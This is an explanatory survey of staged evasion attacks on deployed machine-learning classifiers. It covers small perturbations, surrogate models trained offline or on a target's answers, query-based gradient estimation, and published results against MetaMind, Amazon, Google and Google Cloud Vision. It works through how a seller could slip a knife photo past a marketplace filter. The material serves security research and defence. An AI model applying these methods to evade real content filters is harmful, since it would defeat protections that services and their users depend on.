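# Small-Change, Multi-Stage Attacks on Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

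## Small input changes and staged attacks: the basic ideas

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit what a model has learned from data, rather than ordinary software bugs. Evasion attacks, one family of these, begin after an organisation has deployed its model. The attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, but does not change the model itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. The target model is the deployed model that the attacker wants to mislead.

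Suppose an online marketplace runs every photograph through a classifier that blocks pictures of knives, and a seller wants to list one anyway. The seller could upload the photograph, have it refused, change it slightly and try again several hundred times, but the marketplace can easily notice that. A more patient seller downloads a few thousand ordinary pictures of knives, ladles and chopping boards and trains a classifier at home to tell them apart. The seller can then test thousands of faint changes on the home-made classifier without sending anything to the marketplace. Once that classifier labels the knife a ladle, while a buyer would still see the same knife, the seller uploads the picture, perhaps after one or two trial runs.

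This combination of a small change and a staged campaign has no settled name, and the standard reference works list its parts separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate headings for evasion with full knowledge of the model, evasion through queries, and attacks that carry over from one model to another. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit MITRE, has separate entries for collecting datasets, building a stand-in model, crafting the altered input, checking that it works and using it.

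### The smallest change that alters the answer

Evasion is older than modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to 1988 and date the demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. In practice, spammers disguised common spam words or padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2013 two groups independently recast evasion as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve by following a model's gradient, which measures how the output changes with each input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) dealt with malicious PDF files. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) dealt with image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

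Write $x$ for an input, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph, $f(x)$ for the label that the model assigns to it, and $d$ for the perturbation. The attacker's problem is then

$$\text{minimise } \|d\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+d) \neq f(x).$$

The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a different answer. Szegedy and colleagues posed a stricter version, which required one particular wrong label and kept every pixel of the altered picture within the valid range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). There is no formula for the exact solution with neural networks, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion across 64 pictures was about 0.0065 per pixel,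 less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

The symbol $\|d\|$ stands for the size of the change, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. Three are usual:

- The number of elements changed, written $L_0$, ignores how much each one moved.
- The Euclidean length, $L_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The largest single change, $L_\infty$ or the max norm, ignores how many elements moved.

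A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.01, the perturbation has 150,528 changed elements, a Euclidean length of about 3.9 and a largest single change of 0.01. If the attacker instead changes one number from 0 to 1, all three measures equal 1. The single bright speck is the smaller perturbation by the Euclidean measure, but the faint haze over the whole picture is a hundred times smaller by the max norm, and it is the one a viewer would miss.

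Outside images, a change often has to be measured by something other than its visibility, and Biggio and colleagues argue that the measure should reflect the effort the manipulation takes. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense. An attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it, and one addition may shift several of the detector's features at once. In such cases, counting the altered elements works better than measuring the length of the change.

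Many attacks instead fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows, and search within it for the change that misleads the model most. Biggio and colleagues prefer this form because an input that barely crosses the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate" stops working as soon as the defender tightens the threshold slightly. An attacker who works on a stand-in model also has reason to move the input well past the boundary, since the target's boundary will not be in exactly the same place.

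### Why many tiny changes add up

A change of one part in a hundred can matter even to a classifier that copes with bad lighting and blurry photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation that most introductions still use, and it needs only a linear model.

Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and answers "knife" when the total is high enough. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. A change of 0.01 to one typical number then moves the total by 0.00001, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every number whose weight is positive and raise every number whose weight is negative. All the products now move in the same direction, and the total falls by

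$$\varepsilon \times m \times n = 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 1.5,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change to each input, $m$ the mean size of the weights and $n$ the number of inputs. If the total is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a fall of 1.5 divides the odds by about 4.5. A picture that the model rated 60 per cent likely to show a knife drops to about 25 per cent.

The largest single change stays at 0.01 however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows with their number, provided the average weight does not shrink as inputs are added. Whether it shrinks depends on the model. The shift is large because the attacker chooses the direction of each change deliberately. If the attacker picked each sign by tossing a coin, the contributions would mostly cancel. The expected shift would be zero, and with weights of equal size a typical shift would be about 0.004,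 nearly 400 times smaller than the deliberate one.

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured this gap on handwritten digits. For one small network, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5 per cent. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got half of them right. So a developer who tests a model with random noise learns very little about its behaviour under attack.

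Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same trick should work on them because designers build them from nearly linear pieces, which are easier to train. The gradient of the error with respect to each input takes the place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a simple linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of the images wrong and a stronger network 89.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 produced an error rate of about 87 per cent. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, although people read the digits without difficulty. The change was imperceptible in their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, where $\varepsilon$ was 0.007,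 about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Their main evidence for the linear account is that a method requiring so little computation works, which is good but not conclusive evidence. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns in the data that do predict the label but mean nothing to human perception. An attacker does not need to know which account is right, because both predict that the useful direction depends on the task and the data as well as on the particular model, and the staged attack relies on this.

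### What the attacker knows

The sign trick requires the model's weights or gradient. An attacker who has these and the rest of the model has white-box access. Most commercial services return only answers, which is black-box access, and each input the attacker sends to get an answer is a query. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes score-based from decision-based access. With score-based access, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class and can tell whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the final label, so most small changes appear to do nothing.

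Black-box attackers have two basic methods. In a query attack, the attacker finds the perturbation by querying the target repeatedly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main difficulty is the number of queries, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. A transfer attack avoids most or all of these queries. The attacker builds a surrogate model, to which they have full (white-box) access, finds an adversarial example for it and sends that example to the target. A hybrid attack starts with the surrogate and finishes with queries to the target.

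An attacker who lacks the model but has data with the same distribution as the target's training data falls somewhere between these two levels of access. The NIST taxonomy lists this as one of the usual gray-box assumptions. Bitton and colleagues list access to such data as a separate capability, "surrogate data access". MITRE nevertheless classifies attacks that use a stand-in model as "Black-Box Transfer". This usage is common because the attacker still cannot inspect the target.

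### The stages of the attack

The whole campaign has five steps. The ATLAS entries in the table are separate techniques, and MITRE does not bind them into one attack.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Nearest ATLAS entry | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collects genuine data of the kind the target handles | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Offline |
| Train | Trains its own model on those data | Create Proxy AI Model | Offline |
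| Craft | Searches for a small perturbation that misleads its own model | Craft Adversarial Data | Offline |
| Probe | Sends some queries to the target and adjusts the perturbation | Verify Attack | Online |
| Submit | Sends the finished adversarial example | Evade AI Model | Online |

Offline work happens on the attacker's own machines, while online work reaches the target, whose owner can record it. MITRE notes that offline staging is difficult to mitigate because it happens outside the target's systems. In the example, the marketplace owner has no log of the pictures the seller downloaded or the classifier the seller trained.

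How much of an attack the target's owner can observe varies from case to case. If the owner hosts the dataset, a download may leave a trace. Some attackers label their training data with the target's own answers, so part of the training stage happens online. In a pure query attack, the attacker crafts the input by querying the target. At the other extreme, a confident attacker skips the probing and submits a single input designed to look ordinary. MITRE notes that even the checking step may be hard to detect, since it can take very few queries, or none if the attacker has an offline copy of the model.

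### Pretraining is not poisoning

In these attacks, pretraining means that the attacker trains its own model on genuine data before the attack itself. This is largely unrelated to the more common use of the word. In work on language models and in the NIST glossary, pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a developer trains a large model on broad, unlabelled data.

People also confuse the staged attack with poisoning, because both involve training and data. A poisoning attacker corrupts the target by slipping bad examples into its training data or tampering with its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, in which researchers showed that an attacker could send spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well, until it was of little use. Backdoor poisoning is subtler,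 because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later submits inputs that contain it.

In the staged attack, the target's training data stay clean and its parameters never change. The attacker also uses clean data, such as real photographs, transactions or files, and has reason to keep them accurate, since errors would make its own model a worse guide to the target. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a defender can usually notice poisoning that degrades a whole model by watching its accuracy. The staged attack leaves accuracy on everyone else's inputs unchanged. Inspecting the training data does not help either, since there is nothing wrong with them.

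### Three uses of pretraining

Attackers put pretraining to three different uses, and the experiments on real services differ mainly in which of them they rely on.

**Imitating the target.** The attacker trains a surrogate model to do the same job as the target, then attacks the surrogate. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to mislead another. Biggio and colleagues included this method in their 2013 framework. Their "limited knowledge" attacker knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but doesn't have the trained model or its data. The attacker therefore collects a substitute dataset from the same distribution, such as legitimate and spam emails from another source.

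Early evidence showed that adversarial examples transfer between models, but at widely varying rates. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made from one digit classifier also misled others, including networks trained on a separate half of the data. In their comparison of six models of different designs, the error that one model's examples caused in another ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. The high figures came mostly from heavily regularised linear models, whose examples also carried larger distortions, so the size of the change explains some of that success. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a more worrying result. Training a network on adversarial examples cut its error under direct attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, examples made from the original network still caused an error rate of 19.6 per cent in the hardened one, slightly higher than under direct attack.

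Those experiments favored the attacker in one respect, because the surrogate and the target were trained on the same collection of images. When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tried to test large technology companies' models through the official interfaces, they needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used. To measure the effect of such mismatches, they collected one set of 10,000 images through Bing and another through Google for each of three simple tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), and they varied the model design and the balance between the two classes. In about 13,000 tests, differences in data source, class balance or design each noticeably reduced the attacks' success. The tasks were all two-way image problems, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to fraud or malware. In any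 of these settings, though, real attackers do not know how far their surrogate differs from the target, and they use the probing stage to find out.

**Modelling normal data.** Here the attacker learns what legitimate inputs look like, whatever the target may do with them. Biggio and colleagues had a technical reason to want this. An attacker who follows the gradient of a surrogate can end up in a region where no real examples lie. The surrogate's score there is close to arbitrary, because nothing in its training data constrained it, and the target may well disagree. They therefore added a second term to the attacker's objective:

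$$\text{minimise } \hat g(x) - \lambda\, \hat p(x \mid \text{legitimate}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{distance}(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $x^0$ is the original malicious input, $\hat g$ is the surrogate's score for "malicious", and $\hat p$ estimates how densely legitimate examples cluster around $x$. The attacker uses $\lambda$ to set how much weight to give to resembling those examples. Biggio and colleagues call the added term the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. The path to an input that looks legitimate is longer and may require more modifications, but the resulting input is more likely to evade the target. It should also be harder for an anomaly detector to pick out, because it lies where legitimate inputs are common.

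**Starting the query search from a better place.** A query attacker with no prior knowledge must find the useful direction by experiment. The simplest method is to change one input value at a time and watch the score, which would take 150,528 queries to estimate a single gradient for the picture above. Published methods need far fewer queries, but they still use some to learn things the attacker could have learned from a pretrained model without querying the target. A surrogate's gradient gives a first guess at the direction, and a model of normal data narrows the search to changes that occur in real inputs. Either one helps if it is better than a random start, even if it isn't accurate enough to mislead the target by itself, so this use of pretraining places lower demands on the attacker's data than imitation does.

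Sending fewer queries also affects the attacker's chances of being caught, because the target's owner has less traffic to inspect. Stateful detectors, which compare each new query with earlier ones, depend on that traffic.

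## Copying a remote classifier through its answers: MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker with almost no data could build a useful surrogate model by letting the target label the training images. They misled classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google using only the final label for each image they sent. They presented this in 2016, and published it in 2017, as the first practical attack of its kind on a remotely hosted neural network. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and the success rates are not evidence about what Amazon or Google sell today.

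### Letting the surrogate choose the questions

Earlier surrogate attacks needed a labelled dataset from the same kind of source as the target's training data. Papernot and colleagues had in mind models trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, and thought most attackers could not get such a dataset. Their attacker collects a handful of images and uses the target to label them.

The difficulty is choosing which other images to send. Sending every possible image is impossible in practice, because even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images that the target handles.

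Their solution uses the surrogate itself to pick the queries. The attacker queries the target for the labels of the starting images and trains a first, poor surrogate on them. The attacker then makes one new image from each old one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the target's label for $x$, and $F_y$ is the surrogate's score for that label. The derivative measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every pixel moves by a tenth of the brightness range, up or down, whichever raises the score. The attacker sends the new images to the target and adds them, with the labels it returns, to the old set. The attacker then retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats the round.

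This is the sign trick of Goodfellow and colleagues, used for a different purpose. The new images lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. Its errors there harm the attack most, and the target's labels correct them. The surrogate can be poor at reading digits as long as its decision boundaries are in roughly the same places as the target's. Exact copying takes far more queries. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which Papernot and colleagues discuss, needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network.

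The query count follows from the doubling. Each round makes one new image per old image, so $n$ starting images become $n \times 2^{\rho}$ after $\rho$ rounds. Old labels stay valid, and the total number of queries therefore equals the final size of the set. With 100 starting images and six doublings, that is

$$100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400,$$

and the last round alone accounts for 3,200 of them. Ten doublings would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues avoided this by letting the set double three times and then extending only 400 randomly chosen images per round, which brings ten rounds down to $100 \times 2^3 + 400 \times 7 = 3{,}600$. Even so, the loop sends long runs of near-copies of the same few pictures, the pattern that stateful detectors look for.

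### Real digits and digits drawn on a trackpad

MetaMind ran an online service that trained a neural network on a customer's dataset and then returned labels for new inputs. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours they could query a classifier with 94.97 per cent accuracy, but they could not see its design, parameters or training method.

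They then attacked it twice, starting once with 150 real digits from the part of MNIST that the target had not trained on, and once with 100 digits, ten of each, that they drew on a laptop trackpad. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on the remaining real test digits after each doubling, with image counts calculated from the starting sizes.

| Doublings | Real start: images labelled | Real start: accuracy | Hand-drawn start: images labelled | Hand-drawn start: accuracy |
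|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The surrogate that started from real digits reached 65 per cent accuracy with 600 labels, while the other needed 6,400 labels to reach 67 per cent. This measure favours the real digits because the test images came from the same collection as they did.

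The gap between the two surrogates was much smaller in the attack. Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 real test digits with the fast gradient sign method, using each surrogate's gradient and moving every pixel by 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24 per cent of the images from the first surrogate and 78.72 per cent of those from the hand-drawn one. Part of this gap may come from the first surrogate's extra 3,200 queries rather than from its better data. At a perturbation of 0.2, building the surrogate from real digits gave no advantage.

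A second experiment, on a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained themselves, also showed that a less accurate surrogate can be just as useful for an attack. A surrogate that began with 500 images reached 60.12 per cent accuracy, against 71.42 per cent for two that began with 1,000, but its adversarial examples misled the target about as often as theirs or more often. At a perturbation of 0.3, the examples from all three surrogates misled the target between 64 and 69 per cent of the time.

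The attacker needed only a hundred inputs resembling real ones and could make them by hand. Whether an attacker can do this depends heavily on the task. Anyone can draw a plausible 7, but few people can invent a plausible bank transaction without having seen many real ones.

### Amazon, Google and the size of the change

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, two services that also trained models on customers' data. They uploaded MNIST to both and got classifiers with about 92 per cent accuracy. Each attack started from 100 real test digits and used a neural network or logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the surrogate. The perturbation was again 0.3 per pixel. Each rate is the share of 10,000 altered digits that the hosted model misclassified.

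| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with the cap) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The headline figures of 96.19 per cent for Amazon and 88.94 per cent for Google come from the row with the fewest queries, 800. The linear surrogate probably did so well against Amazon because, according to Amazon's documentation, the hosted model was a form of logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model Google used. The 2,000-query row combines the cap with a second refinement, which reverses the direction of the step $\lambda$ every few rounds to keep pixel values in the new images from accumulating at pure black and pure white.

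These rates somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because they count every altered digit, including the 5 to 8 per cent that the models would have misread anyway. A shift of 0.3 is also plainly visible, so the experiment demonstrates the staged part of the attack much better than the small-change part. Still, most of the errors were probably due to the direction of the change, because Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise of that size caused few errors.

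The larger limitation is that the researchers did not attack a product that MetaMind, Amazon or Google had trained for its own use. The companies supplied the training software and the servers, but Papernot and colleagues supplied the data and owned the accounts. The researchers still could not see the models' internals, which made the test fairer than earlier laboratory work.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, did attack such products. They sent 36,000 altered photographs for each of two tasks to the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained their surrogates offline, on a few thousand photographs for the object-recognition task, and took no labels from the targets. Averaged over all their settings for that task, the services missed the right label for 23.2 per cent of the pictures at Google, 19.3 per cent at Baidu,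 7.1 per cent at Amazon and 6.4 per cent at Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these numbers, since they had to decide by hand which of each service's many labels counted as correct. (Amazon's service described one handwritten zero as "Text", "Number" and "Symbol".)

The gap between 23 per cent and 89 per cent has at least three causes, and nobody has separated their effects. The commercial models were larger and had been trained on far more data, the task was harder to score, and the surrogates had not learned from the targets' answers. Starting the surrogate from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, made little difference. It lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points for objects and raised it by 1 to 2 points for recognising a person's gender.

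### Why an error carries over

The attack works only because the target makes the same mistakes as the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the fast gradient sign method. Its perturbation depends only on the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so two models with the same signs would yield identical perturbations.

Partial agreement is enough. Take the knife classifier of the previous section, where an attacker with the true weights shifted the total by 1.5. Suppose that a surrogate gets the sign right for 60 per cent of the inputs and wrong for 40 per cent, and that all weights have equal size. The shift is then

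$$(0.6 - 0.4) \times 1.5 = 0.3.$$

That is a fifth of the full effect, but about 75 times the typical effect of random signs. The attacker can make up the difference with a perturbation five times as large, which helps explain why transfer attacks usually need bigger changes than attacks with full access.

Papernot and colleagues checked the idea by comparing sign patterns over 10,000 digits. A statistical test of independence gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for surrogate-target pairs, against 596 for two random patterns. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the strokes are, and grew with each round of training. Surrogates whose examples transferred less well agreed with the target on fewer pixels. But the surrogates were trained on the target's labels, so some agreement was expected. The test also doesn't explain why models trained independently of each other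 would agree.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that different models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, and that the perturbation lines up with those weights. According to the literature review in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), later work found that this does not hold for models trained on ImageNet. The linear account may be right about why small changes add up but wrong, or at least incomplete, about why they transfer.

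Another explanation is that models learn patterns in the data that are predictive but mean nothing to people. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns "non-robust features", because a small perturbation can reverse them. Two models trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that reverses them will mislead both. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) points out that this explains the models' behaviour but not how they store the patterns.

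Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism for how networks store features. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. A change along one direction then also affects the features that overlap with it, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects to produce a wrong answer. If the data lead two networks to the same arrangement, the same change should work on both.

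They tested this on small networks with artificial data. When the inputs were independent of one another, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between runs. This rose to 33 per cent when the inputs were linked in pairs and 98 per cent when a single pattern linked all of them. In networks with enough room for every class, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples. In image classifiers with two internal dimensions for ten classes, the predicted side effects of an attack correlated closely with the real ones (0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

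So the mechanism is strong only in cramped networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for the vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis are similarly cautious in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), concluding from toy models and one standard image network that superposition is at least one causal factor.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide the most direct evidence on what two models must share for attacks to transfer between them. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, they trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked every detector with examples made using every other one, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Both attack methods succeeded more than 99 per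 cent of the time on the surrogate, the detector used to make the examples. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21 per cent of the time on average, and a method that optimises perturbations to survive slight rotations, shifts and noise succeeded 19.52 per cent of the time.

Sharing any of these properties raised the rate, but their order of importance depended on the attack. For AutoAttack, a shared network design added 22 percentage points and shared training data only 3. For the second method, shared pretraining added 21 points, shared data 19 and a shared design 13. The second method's results fit the data-based explanations, while AutoAttack's fit something closer to Goodfellow's account, which I think is evidence against a single cause. The pretraining result also matters to a defender who builds on a public pretrained model, since the attacker can download the same one.

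Low averages can mislead, however. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images would get past a detector if the attacker could pick the best example for each image from a large pool of surrogates. Even after they excluded surrogates with the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images, an average of 64.48 per cent would get past. That is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to query the target to learn which example works. Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that predicting this in advance is close to impossible for an unseen target, according to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025).

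### What hiding the gradient does and does not prevent

A defender might try to stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradients useless. Papernot and colleagues trained a local digit classifier on adversarial examples with a perturbation of 0.15 and then attacked it at 0.3. The fast gradient sign method misled it on 10.12 per cent of images when they used the classifier's own gradient, and on 38.54 per cent when they used a surrogate's, even though the surrogate attack needs less access to the classifier. The defence had flattened the classifier's response close to its training images, so its gradient no longer helped an attacker, but the classifier still made mistakes further out. The surrogate had no such flat region, so its gradient gave the attacker a usable direction.

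Training on larger perturbations was a much better defence. When the researchers trained the target on perturbations of 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded on only 1.31 per cent of images at 0.3 and 10.30 per cent at 0.4. *RobustBlack* (2024) surveys later results, which also show that attacks built on ordinary surrogates transfer poorly to targets trained this way.

An attacker can also harden the surrogate by training it on adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made with hardened surrogates transferred more widely than those made with ordinary ones. This is probably because hardened models rely on the broad, meaningful parts of a picture, while ordinary ones rely on small local details that differ from model to model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that transfer was weak between ordinary classifiers and strong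 between hardened ones, even when the hardened models had different designs and the attack was simple.

There is little other evidence to guide the choice of surrogate. Earlier laboratory work favoured simple models, but Mao and colleagues found no design that was best against the commercial services. Both they and Alecci and colleagues found that simpler surrogates do not always transfer better.

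### Spending each query on training or on attacking

Papernot and colleagues fixed the number of training rounds in advance, which is a difficult choice for an attacker with a limited number of queries. The attacker can use each query either to get a label that improves the surrogate or to try a finished adversarial example, which might succeed immediately. Stopping training too early means that few examples transfer, while stopping too late leaves few queries for trying them.

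Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021), in *AMEBA*, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The two machines here are "train" and "attack". Training counts as a win if the new label improves the surrogate's accuracy in cross-validation, a test on held-out parts of its own data. Attacking counts as a win if the target misclassifies the example. Before each query, the program draws a plausible success rate for each action, based on that action's record so far, and takes the action with the higher draw. Draws for an action with a short record vary widely, so the program still tries it occasionally.

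The researchers tested AMEBA with a budget of 1,000 queries, using the first 100 to get labels for training an initial surrogate. The targets were standard classifiers that they had trained themselves on three public datasets: spam emails, wine quality and RNA sequences. They compared AMEBA with 15 fixed plans, which switched from training to attacking after between 100 and 800 labels. A real attacker could not know beforehand which of these plans would work best.

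AMEBA beat even the best fixed plan. Against a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, it produced 395 successful evasions to the plan's 245 on the spam data, 411 to 290 on the RNA data, and 241 to 230 on the wine data. In a separate test on handwritten digits against neural networks, with 3,000 queries, AMEBA gained between 22 and 40 per cent.

AMEBA's gain came from making more attempts rather than from better examples. On the spam data, 78 to 84 per cent of its attempts against the random forest succeeded, compared with 89 to 94 per cent for the best fixed plan. AMEBA also kept any input for which the current surrogate offered no promising perturbation and came back to it once the surrogate had improved. When Calzavara and colleagues removed this step, AMEBA fell behind the best fixed plan against the tree-based targets on the spam data.

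These counts are useful to an attacker with hundreds of spam messages who doesn't care which ones get through, but much less useful to the seller with one photograph of a knife. AMEBA still needs the target to label every training example, as the original loop did. Using a model pretrained on real images can reduce this labeling, and doing so cut the number of queries in a later attack on Google Cloud Vision.

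## Google Cloud Vision: how pretraining on real images cut the number of queries

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that returns labels, such as "skiing" or "snow", for any photograph a customer uploads. Google trained the underlying model on its own data, unlike the models that Papernot and colleagues attacked. Outsiders do not know the model's design, its training photographs or the full set of labels it can return. Several research groups attacked Cloud Vision between 2018 and 2023, and the number of queries per picture fell from hundreds to a handful, mostly because the later groups started from models pretrained on real photographs.

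### Estimating the gradient from the answers alone

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used no surrogate. They wanted the model to give one particular wrong label of their choice. Researchers call this a targeted attack, and it is much harder than an untargeted one, in which any wrong label will do. An attacker with full access would compute the gradient of the chosen label's score. Ilyas and colleagues estimated it by trying random changes:

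$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the target's score for the chosen label, $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise covering the whole picture, $\sigma$ is a small number (0.001) that keeps the noise faint, and $m$ is the number of patterns. Each pattern requires two queries, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. The pattern's weight in the sum is positive if adding the noise gives a higher score than subtracting it, negative if it gives a lower score, and zero if the scores are equal. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction of the estimate, trims the total change to fit the perturbation budget, and repeats.

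Each estimate is very rough. If the score changes almost linearly near the picture, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/N}$, where $N$ is the number of values in the picture. A cosine of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 noisy copies per estimate, so $m$ was 25, and their pictures had $299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ values. That gives

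$$\sqrt{25/268{,}203} \approx 0.01,$$

about five times better than a single random guess. The attack still works because the useful part of each step points the same way every time, while the rest mostly cancels.

The method was tested on Inception-v3, a public photograph classifier, with 1,000 pictures and changes of at most 0.05 to each pixel value. It produced the chosen label for 99.2 per cent of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. The one-value-at-a-time method needs far more queries than that to estimate a single gradient.

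Commercial services reveal less than the full set of scores. When the researchers could see only the top label and its score, they started from a photograph that already had the chosen label, such as "dog", and moved it towards the original picture in stages while keeping "dog" among the answers. This succeeded for 93.6 per cent of the pictures but took a median of 49,624 queries. With only a label and no score, the median was 2.7 million. Clarifai, another image service, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 per picture with full scores, $113 with the top label and its score, and $6,500 with only a label.

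They published one example against Cloud Vision, without a query count. They made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog" with 91 per cent confidence by changing pixel values by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the main experiment. The service still returned the labels "Snow", "Winter" and "Ice". The example showed that a targeted attack on the service was possible, but a method that needs tens of thousands of queries per picture is expensive and easy to notice.

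### Two ways to combine a surrogate with queries

Transfer attacks need few queries but often fail to produce the chosen label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which Liu and colleagues built examples on several surrogate models and sent them to Clarifai. They used no queries to find the examples, but only 18 per cent of the examples got the chosen label.

Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and divided the hybrids into two kinds. In one, the surrogate helps the query search by supplying a better starting point or a smaller range of perturbations to search. In the other, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogates, either by retraining them or by deciding how much weight each one should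 have in a group.

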